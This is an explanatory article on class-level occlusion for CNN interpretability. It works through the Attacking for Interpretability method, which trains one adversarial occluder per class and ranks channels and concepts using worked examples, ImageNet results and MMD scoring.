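# Learned occlusion as a way to estimate which features matter to a whole class in a convolutional network

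## What does it mean for a feature to matter to a whole class?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra" or "car wheel". Many are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which learn visual patterns from labelled photographs. Nobody writes these patterns down, so researchers have to experiment on the trained network to find out which ones it uses. Occlusion is one of the simplest such experiments. The experimenter hides, disturbs or switches off part of the picture or the network and measures how much the output changes.

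Most occlusion studies explain a network's predictions one picture at a time. Fewer studies examine what the network relies on across all the pictures of a class, which is harder than it looks. For zebras, this means finding out whether stripes matter to the network's predictions in general, and how much they matter compared with grass or hooves.

### The parts of a convolutional classifier

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) studies a network of realistic size that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a small grid of learned weights that covers 7 by 7 pixels. A filter slides across the image, and at each position the network computes a weighted sum of the pixels underneath and replaces any negative sum with zero. The result, called the filter's response, is large where the image resembles the filter's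 pattern. One filter's responses at all positions make up a feature map, or channel, so the first layer turns one image into 96 channels. A pooling step then keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks every channel from 110 by 110 positions to 55 by 55.

Four more convolutional layers follow, each applying its filters to the channels of the layer before. The fifth has 256 channels of 13 by 13 positions. Zeiler and Fergus looked for the image patches that most strongly activated individual channels and found a progression with depth: corners and edges in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole keyboards and dogs in layer 5. One layer-5 channel responded to the grass behind the objects.

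A feature is a visual pattern, such as a striped texture, that a unit inside the network responds to. An input pixel is not a feature in this sense, although many papers use the word for pixels as well.

Two layers of 4,096 units follow the convolutional layers, and then an output layer produces a raw score for each class, called its logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the network predicts the class with the largest probability. Because the total is fixed, a class's probability can fall when another class's logit rises, even if its own logit stays the same. An occlusion study therefore has to state whether it measures logits or probabilities.

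### Hiding part of one image

Let *f*(*x*) be the logit of the class of interest on image *x*. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that explain single predictions, write the importance of a patch as

importance of a patch = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with the patch replaced).

Suppose the logit for "Pomeranian" is 12 on some photograph. Covering the dog's face with a grey square lowers the logit to 7, so the face scores 5. Covering a piece of lawn with the square instead lowers it to 11.9, so the lawn scores 0.1.

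Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square over the image and plotted the output at each position as a heatmap. They recorded the probability of the correct class, whereas the formula uses the logit. In the first of their three published examples, a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, this probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the prediction changed to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active layer-5 channel responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture of an Afghan hound with people, the most active channel responded to the human faces, but the classifier was most sensitive to the dog. Researchers use occlusion because, as the last two examples show, how strongly a feature responds is a poor guide to how much the class score depends on it.

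Covering part of an image with a grey square hides the original content but also adds a new shape. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found in experiments with their own software that the colour of the box affected the measured importance. CNNs are very sensitive to edges, and a plain box adds some. Filling the box with random pixel values lowers the risk of adding a new pattern. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) describe another option in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, which is to fill the box with plausible content from a generative model. Whatever fills the box, the score compares the original patch with that particular replacement.

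### From one image to a class

A heatmap of this sort is a local explanation, which means it explains one prediction on one image. A class-level explanation describes what the network relies on across all images of a class. In *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution* (2020), Wu, Su and colleagues give the example of how closely a banded texture is related to the zebra class. They also introduce Attacking for Interpretability (AfI), which trains one disturbance pattern for an entire class. Like many others, they call such explanations "global", but the word has several meanings in this literature. Samek and colleagues use it for the search for an input that maximizes a class score, and Covert, Lundberg and Lee, in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), use it for a model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

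Averaging the heatmaps of every image in a class fails to explain the class when the images are ordinary photographs, because the object appears in different places. Suppose ten photographs each show a bird in a different tenth of the frame, and each heatmap correctly gives 5 to the tenth with the bird and 0 to the rest. The average is 0.5 everywhere, so the bird is no longer visible in it.

Grouping similar heatmaps instead of averaging them has the same problem. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) discusses SpRAy, a method that clusters heatmaps to find recurring strategies. If a network has learned to rely on a watermark that appears in different places in different images, SpRAy would probably return a separate cluster for each place, even though the network is using only one strategy. The paper proposes averaging importance over labelled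 regions of the image, so that the scores for "watermark" are pooled wherever the watermark appears. This works for the labelled regions, but someone has to choose them beforehand, and a pattern that spans two regions or has no label gets no score of its own.

Position is less of a problem in some tasks. In *Convolutional Neural Network Models and Interpretability for the Anisotropic Reynolds Stress Tensor*, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, Sondak and Protopapas (2021) trained a CNN to predict a component of the turbulent stress at each point between the two walls of a channel. The input is a row of numbers that describes how the average velocity changes from one wall to the other. They slid a window along the row, set the entries under it to zero, and recorded the absolute change in the total prediction error. In agreement with the physics, the region near the wall mattered most in all three kinds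 of flow they tried: ordinary channel flow, flow between plates with one plate moving, and flow with fluid blown in through one wall and sucked out through the other.

Here each position in the input stands for a place in the channel, so "near the wall" means the same thing in every profile. Averaging the maps would therefore make sense, once the profiles, which differ in their number of points, had been put on a common scale of distance from the wall. The study did not average them. Each of its plots covers a single test profile, and its network predicts quantities, not classes. Among images, positions are nearly as consistent across passport photographs or aligned medical scans, but not across holiday photographs of dogs.

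Scoring features inside the network avoids the problem for photographs in general. A filter applies the same weights at every position, so stripes in the top left corner and stripes in the bottom right activate the same channel. Summing the channel's responses over all positions gives one number that can be compared across photographs, wherever the zebra stands.

There is some direct evidence that deeper layers respond consistently to the same part of an object wherever it appears in the image. An earlier version of the occlusion paper, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), includes a small test on five frontal photographs of dogs. They masked the same part of the face in each photograph, noted which units in a layer became more active and which became less active, and measured how often two photographs disagreed about the direction. Lower scores mean better agreement. In layer 5 the score was 0.067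 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly placed masks. Hiding a dog's eye had a fairly consistent effect on the layer's features, even though the eye lay at different pixels each time. By layer 7 the gap had almost closed (0.068 to 0.069 for the parts of the face, against 0.073 for random masks), perhaps because the upper layers are separating breeds. The test used only five dogs, and the margins of error for the nose and the random masks overlap. Still, the result fits the way filters work, and it helps explain why most class-level methods score channels or other internal units.

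### Why features have to be hidden in groups

Once the features are chosen, it is tempting to carry over the sliding-square procedure: switch off one feature, record the fall in the class score, restore it, and go on to the next. A small example shows what goes wrong. Let a class score depend on three features with strengths *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃:

class score = 6 · max(*a*₁, *a*₂) + 2 · *a*₃.

The first two features are substitutes. Either one is enough to add the 6 points, just as a striped flank or a striped neck might be enough for the class "zebra". When all three features have strength 1, the score is 8. Setting a feature's strength to 0 removes it.

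| Features removed | Class score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 0 |
| *a*₁ | 8 | 0 |
| *a*₂ | 8 | 0 |
| *a*₃ | 6 | 2 |
| *a*₁ and *a*₃ | 6 | 2 |
| *a*₂ and *a*₃ | 6 | 2 |
| *a*₁ and *a*₂ | 2 | 6 |
| all three | 0 | 8 |

One-at-a-time occlusion gives *a*₃ a score of 2 and the other two features a score of 0. It ranks the least valuable feature first and makes the pair that accounts for three quarters of the class score look irrelevant. The zeros correctly measure the effect of removing one feature and keeping the rest, but they give the wrong ranking of how much the class score depends on each feature.

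Averaging over many images doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the second feature is missing from one image in five. Removing *a*₁ causes a 6-point drop on those images and no drop on the others. The average drop is 1.2 points, which still ranks *a*₁ below *a*₃.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) contains a similar example. Its toy network has two inputs and an output that stops rising once the inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged. The gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change in an input, is also zero there, so using gradients instead of occlusion would not have helped.

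Real classifiers contain redundancy of this kind. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into 49 patches. They then searched for minimal sets of patches that on their own gave VGG, a well-known CNN, at least 90 per cent of its confidence on the full image. For about 80 per cent of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough, and many images had more than one such set. In one photograph of a goldfinch, three different regions were each enough for VGG to classify it confidently as a goldfinch. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images in which a small patch is enough for the classification, yet removing that patch doesn't lower the network's confidence. Both findings concern regions of single images, so they make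 redundancy among internal features likely but don't measure it.

So features need to be tested in groups, but the number of groups makes this difficult. Covert and colleagues note that removing features one at a time takes one test per feature, while a full account of *d* features takes 2^*d* tests. For the 256 channels of a fifth layer like the one above, that is 256 tests versus roughly 10^77. Wu and colleagues avoid occluding neurons directly for the same two reasons, because hiding them separately ignores how closely they work together and trying every combination takes too much computation.

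There are two main ways to solve this problem. One is to sample groups of features and divide the credit among them. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Covert and colleagues favour, adds the features one by one in every possible order and credits each feature with the average rise it brings. In the example, *a*₁ brings 6 points when it comes before *a*₂ and none when it comes after, so it gets 3. *a*₂ also gets 3, and *a*₃ gets 2. The credits add up to 8, and the features are now ranked sensibly. When there are too many features for an exact calculation, random sampling can approximate the credits.

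The other way is to search for a single group of features whose removal lowers the score a lot for the group's size. For example, the search could add a penalty of 2.5 points for each feature removed and minimize the remaining score plus penalties. Removing nothing gives 8, removing *a*₃ gives 8.5, removing all three gives 7.5, and removing *a*₁ and *a*₂ gives 7, so the search picks that pair. With a penalty below 2 points per feature, the search would also remove *a*₃, and with one above 3 it would remove nothing. A search for the smallest group that *preserves* the full score would instead keep *a*₃ and only one of the two substitutes, and a reader could easily conclude that the other was useless. Covert and colleagues warn that methods which select a group are liable to pick just one member of a correlated set.

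### How the methods differ

Covert and colleagues sorted 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model output they measure and how they summarize the results as a score or a selection. Methods for class-level occlusion in a CNN differ mainly in three practical decisions.

One choice is what to hide, which can be a patch of the image or a channel inside the network. AfI falls between the two because it disturbs the image but estimates importance from the internal activations that change.

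Occlusion methods also differ in where the hiding pattern comes from. The grey square is fixed in advance. Sarpong and Commey describe several alternatives from work on single images. RISE covers the image with many random masks and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible. Meaningful Perturbations trains a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that says how much of each pixel to keep, to lower the class score as far as possible while hiding little of the image. A masker, a second network trained to predict a mask for any image, is fast but adds another model that needs checking. An experimenter can also apply random patterns to channels, switching many off at once and relating the pattern of switches to the output.

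The last decision is whether to fit a separate pattern to each image or a single pattern to the whole class. Separate patterns can exploit details peculiar to each image, and they still have to be combined afterwards. A single pattern is fitted to all the class's images together, which favours features the images share, but it may miss a feature that is decisive in only some of them.

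## How is one occluder trained for a whole class?

AfI trains a single disturbance pattern, called an occluder, for a whole class. The occluder has the same dimensions as an input image. For a class such as zebras, the experimenter subtracts the same occluder values from every photograph, regardless of where the zebra appears. The occluder is trained to be as small as possible while still making the network stop predicting the class.

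The method draws on research into attacks on classifiers. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that adding one faint pattern to almost any photograph can change a network's prediction. They computed a pattern for each of six networks from 10,000 ImageNet training images. The patterns changed the predicted label of 78 to 94 per cent of the validation images, even though each pixel value could change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They set this limit in advance and aimed for patterns that worked on most images of any class, whereas AfI handles one class at a time and is designed to find the smallest pattern that works on every training image.

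### The exact problem

Write an image as a list of numbers *x*, one for each colour value of each pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. Let δ be the occluder, pred(*x*) the class that the network predicts, and *t* a small random change to an image. Wu and colleagues define the occluder for class *y* as the δ with the smallest l1 size,

‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|,

for which all of the following hold for every training image *xᵢ*:

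- pred(*xᵢ* − δ) ≠ *y*
- pred(*t*(*xᵢ* − δ)) ≠ *y*
- pred(*t*(*xᵢ*)) = pred(*xᵢ*) = *y*
- every value of *xᵢ* − δ lies between −1 and 1.

The occluder δ is kept small, which is meant to limit how many filters it disturbs. A solid grey rectangle over the whole frame would stop the network from predicting any class, but it would disturb nearly every feature, so we couldn't tell which ones mattered. Measuring the size of δ with the l1 norm also favours patterns that change few inputs. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, describe the l1 norm as a widely used substitute for the number of altered pixels, which is much harder to minimize directly. However, changing fewer pixels does not necessarily disturb fewer filters, because every filter in the first layer passes over every pixel.

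A pattern that has to work on all the images at once should disturb features they share. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fitted patterns to microscope images of bowel tissue, although their networks were vision transformers, not CNNs. Patterns fitted to individual images reduced accuracy on those images from 97.4 per cent to zero, but left accuracy on unseen images at 95 per cent. Patterns fitted to a whole tissue class reduced accuracy to 1.4 per cent on the training images and 29.8 per cent on unseen ones, so they disturbed something that new images of the class also contained.

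The occluder must still succeed after small changes to the image. In AfI, *t* adds random noise of up to 0.04 to each value, or 2 per cent of the full range, and rotates the image by up to 5 degrees in either direction. Wu and colleagues suspected that an occluder trained without this condition would disrupt fragile filters that have little to do with the class. They expected the important filters to respond more steadily to slightly altered images. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) used the same method to train attack patterns, because ordinary ones tend to stop working when the viewing angle changes. They trained theirs on randomly drawn rotations, shifts and noise.

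The formula applies *t* after subtracting δ, so the occluder turns together with the photograph. The condition therefore tests whether the disturbed picture still fools the network after a slight turn, not whether the same fixed pattern would work on a zebra standing at a slightly different angle.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the transformations helped by training occluders without them. They then used small classifiers to recognize each class from the features that AfI had scored as important. Without the transformations, the classifiers' average accuracy fell for three CNNs: from 95.9 to 89.2 per cent for ResNet-50, from 98.3 to 89.0 per cent for GoogLeNet, and from 94.7 to 86.8 per cent for VGG-16. The transformations improved the scores, but the experiment doesn't show that fragile filters were the reason.

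The transformation alone must not change the network's prediction. If rotating a clean photograph already made the network stop predicting the class, a changed prediction on the rotated, occluded copy could not be attributed to the occluder. This condition also limits the problem to images that the network already recognizes.

The range condition prevents the occluder from feeding the network pixel values that no photograph contains. This matters most for patterns that change a few pixels by a lot. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tested an attack that fooled VGG-16 on almost every image by changing 0.037 per cent of the pixels on average. When they clipped the altered pixels to the valid range, the attack fooled the network on only 13 per cent of images.

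The range condition is stricter for a shared occluder. If a pixel value is −1 in one photograph and 1 in another, no nonzero δ can keep both valid, so the occluder cannot change that position. A class with over a thousand training photographs probably has many such positions. A program can avoid this restriction by clipping each occluded image separately, but then the images no longer all receive exactly the same disturbance.

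### An example with two images

Suppose that an image has only two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and that the network predicts class *y* whenever the margin

3 · *x*₁ + *x*₂

is above zero. The margin is the class's logit minus the largest rival logit. Image A is (0.6, 0.2), with a margin of 2.0, and image B is (0.2, 0.5), with a margin of 1.1. Subtracting δ lowers both margins by 3 · δ₁ + δ₂. The table shows some candidate occluders. Where a margin is exactly zero, the occluder needs to be very slightly larger to change the prediction.

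| Occluder (δ₁, δ₂) | Margin of A | Margin of B | l1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| (0.367, 0) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.367 |
| (0.667, 0) | 0 | −0.9 | 0.667 |
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0 | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.9 | 1.0 |

The smallest shared occluder is just over (0.667, 0). Image A sets this size because its prediction is harder to change. Image B needs only a little over (0.367, 0), so the shared occluder pushes it well past the point where its prediction changes. In a real class, one unusually clear photograph could make the shared occluder so large that it disturbs the other images' features more than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a possible remedy when they retrained a network on disturbed images. They kept the pattern's direction fixed but scaled it separately for each image. Here, the occluders would be just over (0.667, 0) for A and just over (0.367,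 0) for B.

Minimizing the l1 size also puts the whole occluder on *x*₁, because a change there lowers the margin three times as fast as the same change to *x*₂. The algorithm of Modas and colleagues uses this fact. When the boundary between two classes is flat, it changes the input with the largest weight first and moves on to the next only when the first reaches the end of its range. If size were measured by straight-line length instead, the smallest occluder would be (0.6, 0.2), which has length 0.632, compared with 0.667 for (0.667, 0).

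This occluder's values don't directly measure importance. Input *x*₂ supplies 0.5 of image B's margin of 1.1, yet δ₂ is zero. AfI avoids this error by scoring changes in activations inside the network, but the occluder still determines which activations change. If changing one very sensitive group of features is enough to stop the network from predicting the class, the occluder may barely change another useful group.

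### The objective that AfI minimizes

The exact problem is difficult to solve because predicted labels change in jumps. A tiny change to δ usually leaves every label as it was, so the optimizer gets no hint about which direction to take. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, dealt with this in attacks on single images by replacing the condition on the label with a smoother quantity and adding it to the size of the disturbance. AfI does something similar. With *f*(*x*) again standing for the logit of class *y*, it minimizes

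(1/*N*) · Σᵢ [ *f*(*xᵢ* − δ) + *f*(*t*(*xᵢ* − δ)) ] + λ · ‖δ‖₁,

where *N* is the number of training images. The sum in brackets pushes down the class's logit on each occluded image and on its transformed copy, while the last term charges for the size of the occluder. In each round the program computes these logits, works out how the objective would respond to a small change in each value of δ, and adjusts δ to lower it. The network's own weights stay fixed. Training stops when the occluder meets all the conditions of the exact problem or when it reaches a preset maximum number of rounds.

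Wu and colleagues make the adjustments with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size separately for each value. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam produced attacks of the same quality as plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, but much faster.

The constant λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes a larger occluder. Wu and colleagues chose it to balance the terms of the objective, but they reported neither its value nor the maximum number of rounds. Carlini and Wagner, who put the constant on the attack term instead of the size term, used a more explicit rule and searched for the smallest value at which the attack succeeded. In their test on handwritten digits, attacks rarely worked with a constant below 0.1. They always worked with a constant above 1, but the disturbances were larger than necessary.

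*A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) also trains one pattern per class with a penalty on the pattern's size, using images of the digits 1, 4 and 9. Its algorithm estimates the direction of each step by making small changes to the pattern and comparing the resulting values of the objective. An experimenter could therefore in principle train a class-wide pattern without access to the network's gradients, though getting AfI's importance scores would still require the network's activations.

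### Where the objective departs from the exact problem

AfI's objective uses an average over images, whereas the exact problem requires the prediction to change on every image. Suppose a class has ten images, and on each of them the class leads its nearest rival by 4 points. One occluder lowers the class's logit by 10 points on nine images and leaves it unchanged on the tenth. Another of the same size lowers it by 5 points on all ten. If the rival logits don't change, the second occluder changes all ten predictions and the first changes only nine. The objective still ranks the first higher, because its average drop is 9 points instead of 5. The stopping rule would let training continue because one prediction hasn't changed, but the objective gives that image no extra weight.

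A lower logit also doesn't guarantee a different prediction. If the class's logit falls from 12 to 8 while its nearest rival falls from 9 to 7, the network still predicts the class. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) trained patterns to make a network misclassify images from chosen classes but not from others. They tried minimizing the plain class logit, and also minimizing the difference between that logit and its largest rival. They set negative differences to zero, so an image stopped affecting this part of the objective once its prediction had changed. They preferred the second version because the plain logit has no lower limit, and lowering it tended to overwhelm the part of the objective that protected other classes. AfI's objective has no such protective part, but it can also keep rewarding a lower logit on images whose predictions have already changed.

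The two-image example shows how much this affects λ. Fix the rival logit at zero, so that the class's logit equals the margin, and leave out the transformed copies. For positive δ₁ and δ₂, the objective becomes

1.55 − 3 · δ₁ − δ₂ + λ · (δ₁ + δ₂).

If λ is above 3, any change raises the objective, so the best occluder is zero. If λ is between 1 and 3, increasing δ₁ always lowers the objective and increasing δ₂ always raises it. Training therefore moves in the right direction, but it continues past 0.667 unless the stopping rule or the pixel range ends it. If λ is below 1, both values keep growing. Adam takes steps of about equal size when the slopes are constant, so it would reach the boundary near (0.5, 0.5), where the occluder is 50 per cent larger than it needs to be. In this example, no value of λ makes the smallest successful occluder the minimum of the objective. Real networks aren't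 linear, so their logits may level off, but the final size of an AfI occluder still depends on λ and on when training stops.

Adam may also produce a less concentrated pattern than the l1 size is meant to favour. The absolute value |δ₁| has a kink at zero, and ordinary gradient steps tend to jump back and forth across it instead of settling there. When Chen and colleagues added an l1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's method, changing its strength made little difference to the attacks. They switched to an algorithm that resets every sufficiently small change to exactly zero after each step. AfI has no such step, so its occluders probably contain many small values where an exact solution would have zeros.

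AfI's printed objective also omits the pixel range, so an experimenter has to enforce it separately. Carlini and Wagner discuss three ways to do this. The first is to clip the image after every step, which can interfere with optimizers such as Adam, whose updates depend on earlier steps. The second is to clip inside the objective, which can leave a pixel stuck beyond the limit, where small changes have no effect. The third is to write each pixel as a smooth function whose values always stay within the range. This is straightforward for one image, but a shared δ has to keep all the images within the range at once.

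Two AfI runs could plausibly produce quite different occluders for the same class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found this kind of variation with a different algorithm, which covers all classes together. They computed five patterns for GoogLeNet by shuffling the same training images into different orders. The patterns looked alike in style, but the similarity between any two never exceeded 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. If two AfI occluders differed in this way, their importance scores would agree only if both occluders suppressed the same features.

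### How well the occluders work

Wu and colleagues picked 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random and, for each of the three CNNs, trained one occluder per class on ImageNet's training images. They also report results on the validation images, which the occluders had not seen. The table gives the average share of images that each network classified correctly.

| Network | Training images, clean | Training images, occluded | Unseen images, clean | Unseen images, occluded |
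|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.7% | 9.7% | 77.6% | 16.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.2% | 9.1% | 74.9% | 26.1% |
| VGG-16 | 81.0% | 10.0% | 73.6% | 16.2% |

A single pattern per class is therefore enough to overturn most predictions for that class, including those on new photographs. The changes in the published examples are hard for a person to notice, and a grey whale still looks like a grey whale after the pattern is subtracted. The occluders also reduce accuracy much less on images of other classes. A pattern's strength alone is unlikely to explain these results, because the networks' accuracy hardly changed when Wang and colleagues replaced a trained pattern with random noise of the same maximum strength.

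With a perfect occluder, the network would misclassify every training image, but it still classified about one in ten correctly. The exact problem therefore remained unsolved, and training must have ended at the maximum number of rounds for at least some classes.

GoogLeNet's occluders generalize worst. Dividing occluded accuracy by clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of the share of correct predictions that stay correct under occlusion. On training images, this share is 11 or 12 per cent for all three networks. On unseen images, it rises to 21 per cent for ResNet-50, 22 per cent for VGG-16 and 35 per cent for GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet's occluders seem to rely more on details of the training photographs.

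This fits poorly with GoogLeNet's score in the test with small classifiers, which was the highest of any network. Wu and colleagues suggest that GoogLeNet may use more consistent combinations of features within a class than the other networks do. If so, its occluders should carry over to new images especially well. The mismatch could arise because the training settings suited some networks better than others, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

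A class with few training images will probably also get a weaker occluder. Zhang and colleagues trained a pattern to lower ResNet-50's accuracy on aircraft classes. When they used ImageNet's full training set, accuracy on test images of aircraft fell by 65 percentage points. With only 100 images per class, less than a tenth of the data, it fell by 52 points. Their pattern also had to avoid lowering accuracy on other classes, so the figures don't transfer directly to AfI.

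Wu and colleagues say that AfI's explanations remain fairly accurate even when the occluder doesn't succeed on every image. A class-level explanation should identify what usually matters, such as leaves for a tree, and can miss the occasional bare tree in winter. They also report that the explanations get worse when the occluder fails on too many images, which they addressed by fine-tuning for individual classes. They give no minimum success rate, so anyone applying AfI to a new class should check the occluder on unseen images before interpreting the scores, and report any settings changed for that class.

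## How does an occluder become a ranking of features and concepts?

Once an occluder is trained, AfI compares the network's internal activations on the class's training images with and without the occluder. The differences show which features the occluder suppressed. AfI turns these differences into one weight per channel, and then into scores for concepts. A concept is a property people can name, such as "striped", represented by a set of example images.

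### From activations to one weight per channel

Wu and colleagues use "neuron" for one filter's response at one position, so a channel of 7 by 7 positions contains 49 neurons. Each neuron gets the score

neuron score = mean activation on clean images − mean activation on occluded images.

A positive score means the occluder lowered the neuron's activation on average. AfI sets negative scores to zero, adds up the scores within each channel, and divides the totals by a constant that brings them between 0 and 1. A fully connected layer has no spatial positions, so each of its units counts as a channel.

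The table follows four invented channels through these steps. Each channel has two positions, left and right, and the constant is the largest total.

| Channel | Clean | Occluded | Neuron scores | After zeroing | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Grass | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | −2, 2 | 0, 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Hooves | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 |
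| Spots | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | −2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

AfI then multiplies each channel by its weight and adds the channels together. The result is the class's meta-detector for that layer. In this example, the meta-detector is 1 · stripes + 0.33 · grass + 0.17 · hooves at each position.

The spots channel became more active under the occluder, which suggests that spots count against the class. Wu and colleagues call such features antagonistic and leave them out of the ranking because they want to explain what supports a prediction. The ranking therefore won't show whether a network tells zebras from leopards partly by the absence of spots.

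The occluder moved the grass channel's activation from the right to the left without changing the total. AfI still gives the channel a weight of 0.33 because it discards the rise on the left before adding up the positions. Adding first would have given zero. The weight also doesn't record where in the frame the activation fell, so it wouldn't show that a network used grass only when it lay along the bottom edge.

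AfI measures falls in raw activation, which aren't comparable between channels because their scales can differ. The occluder silenced the hooves channel completely, yet that channel's weight is a sixth of that of the stripes channel, which kept a quarter of its activation. Multiplying the hooves filter's weights and bias by 10, and dividing by 10 the weights that the next layer applies to the channel, would leave every prediction the same. But the hooves total would rise from 1 to 10 and overtake stripes. Dividing each channel's fall by the usual spread of its activation across images would remove this dependence on scale, but Wu and colleagues describe no such step.

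Averaging over images hides how often a feature matters. A fall of 5 on one image in ten gives the same score as a fall of 0.5 on every image. The meta-detector also merges channels, reducing 2,048 of them to a single 7 by 7 map in one late layer of ResNet-50. In the invented example, a response of 1 could come from stripes of strength 1 or from grass of strength 3.

### Scoring the two-image example

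In the earlier linear example, the network predicts the class when 3 · *x*₁ + *x*₂ is above zero, and the images are A (0.6, 0.2) and B (0.2, 0.5). The smallest shared occluder is just over (0.667, 0). We now add two internal units, each copying one input.

The first unit's mean activation falls from 0.4 to −0.267, so its score is 0.667. The second unit's mean stays at 0.35, so its score is 0. The meta-detector therefore consists of the first unit alone, even though the second contributes 0.35 (23 per cent) of the mean margin of 1.55. An image at (0, 0.9) would belong to the class by a margin of 0.9, but the meta-detector's response would be zero.

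The second unit scores zero because the smallest occluder cancels the evidence from *x*₂ by pushing *x*₁ further down. A smaller occluder is likely to produce a shorter list of features. A score of zero means that suppressing the feature was unnecessary, but the network may still use it.

These units can go below zero, whereas the responses in most CNN layers cannot. If the copying units also replaced negative values with zero, suppressing only the first would still leave margins of 0.2 and 0.5. The occluder would have to suppress both units, and the smallest occluder that works would be (0.6, 0.5), giving scores of 0.4 and 0.35. This ranking includes both units but makes them look almost equally important, although the first supplies 1.2 of the 1.55. The score measures how far a unit's activation fell and omits the factor of 3 that the network later applies to the first unit.

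A feature that scores high for one class may also matter to others. When Wu and colleagues subtracted each occluder from training images of the other 99 classes, ResNet-50's accuracy on those images fell from 87.7 to 60.6 per cent. They suggest that similar classes, such as great white sharks and tiger sharks, share important features. A channel that responds to fins could rank high for both sharks without helping the network tell them apart.

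### Images that excite the meta-detector

A list of 2,048 weights is hard to interpret without knowing what the channels respond to. Labelling the channels one at a time misses concepts that several channels encode jointly, so Wu and colleagues examine the meta-detector as a whole. They do this partly by synthesizing images, adjusting the pixels to raise the meta-detector's total response while penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels to discourage noise.

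Wu and colleagues call the results class impressions. The one for tarantulas shows the animal's texture. ResNet-50's impressions are closer in colour to real photographs than those of GoogLeNet and VGG-16, and Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that ResNet-50 uses colour more.

This is weak evidence on its own. Wu and colleagues already knew which class to look for when they synthesized images for every middle layer and chose by eye the first layer in which the class became recognizable. The smoothness penalty also shapes the images, although Wu and colleagues argue that the impressions come only from the network's knowledge because they used no generative model to make the images look natural. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints like the smoothness penalty may introduce outside biases.

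Networks also process synthesized images differently from photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) compares the activations that the two kinds of image produce at each layer and concludes that such visualizations don't explain how a network handles natural images. They still have some use. In the experiment in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), people saw images that strongly activated part of a network and then guessed which of two new photographs would also strongly activate it. They did well above chance with synthesized examples and better with photographs. Anyone using AfI could therefore show the photographs that most strongly activate the meta-detector alongside the class impression.

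### Measuring the response to a concept

To give a concept a numerical score, AfI feeds the network images of the concept and unrelated images. It records the meta-detector's response to each image and measures how much the responses to the two sets differ. If they differ a lot, AfI counts the concept as important to the class.

The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) define in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. It is the difference between a smooth function's average on one set of responses and its average on the other, with the function chosen to make that difference as large as possible. Without the smoothness limit, the function could jump up at every response in one set and down at every response in the other, and almost any two sets would look completely different.

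In practice nobody has to search for the function. The experimenter chooses a kernel, which is a formula for the similarity of two responses. A common choice gives 1 for identical responses and approaches 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the concept set + average similarity within the unrelated set − 2 · average similarity between the sets.

Suppose the meta-detector's response is 2 to every striped image and 0 to every unrelated one, and the kernel gives these two values a similarity of 0.14. Then MMD² is 1 + 1 − 0.28 = 1.72, and the MMD is about 1.31. If every response were 0, the MMD would be 0.

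The MMD doesn't indicate which set of images produces the stronger response. If the response were 0 to striped images and 2 to unrelated ones, the MMD would again be 1.31. A concept can therefore score highly because its images activate the meta-detector *less* than unrelated images do. Wu and colleagues describe their results as positive connections, but the MMD alone can't establish that they are positive. Comparing the average responses to the two sets would show which set activates the meta-detector more.

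The simplest estimator of the MMD is also biased upward, as Gretton and colleagues point out. A meaningless concept will therefore tend to score above zero, especially when the sets are small. Wu and colleagues report neither the kernel nor the number of images they used, so readers can't tell how large this bias was.

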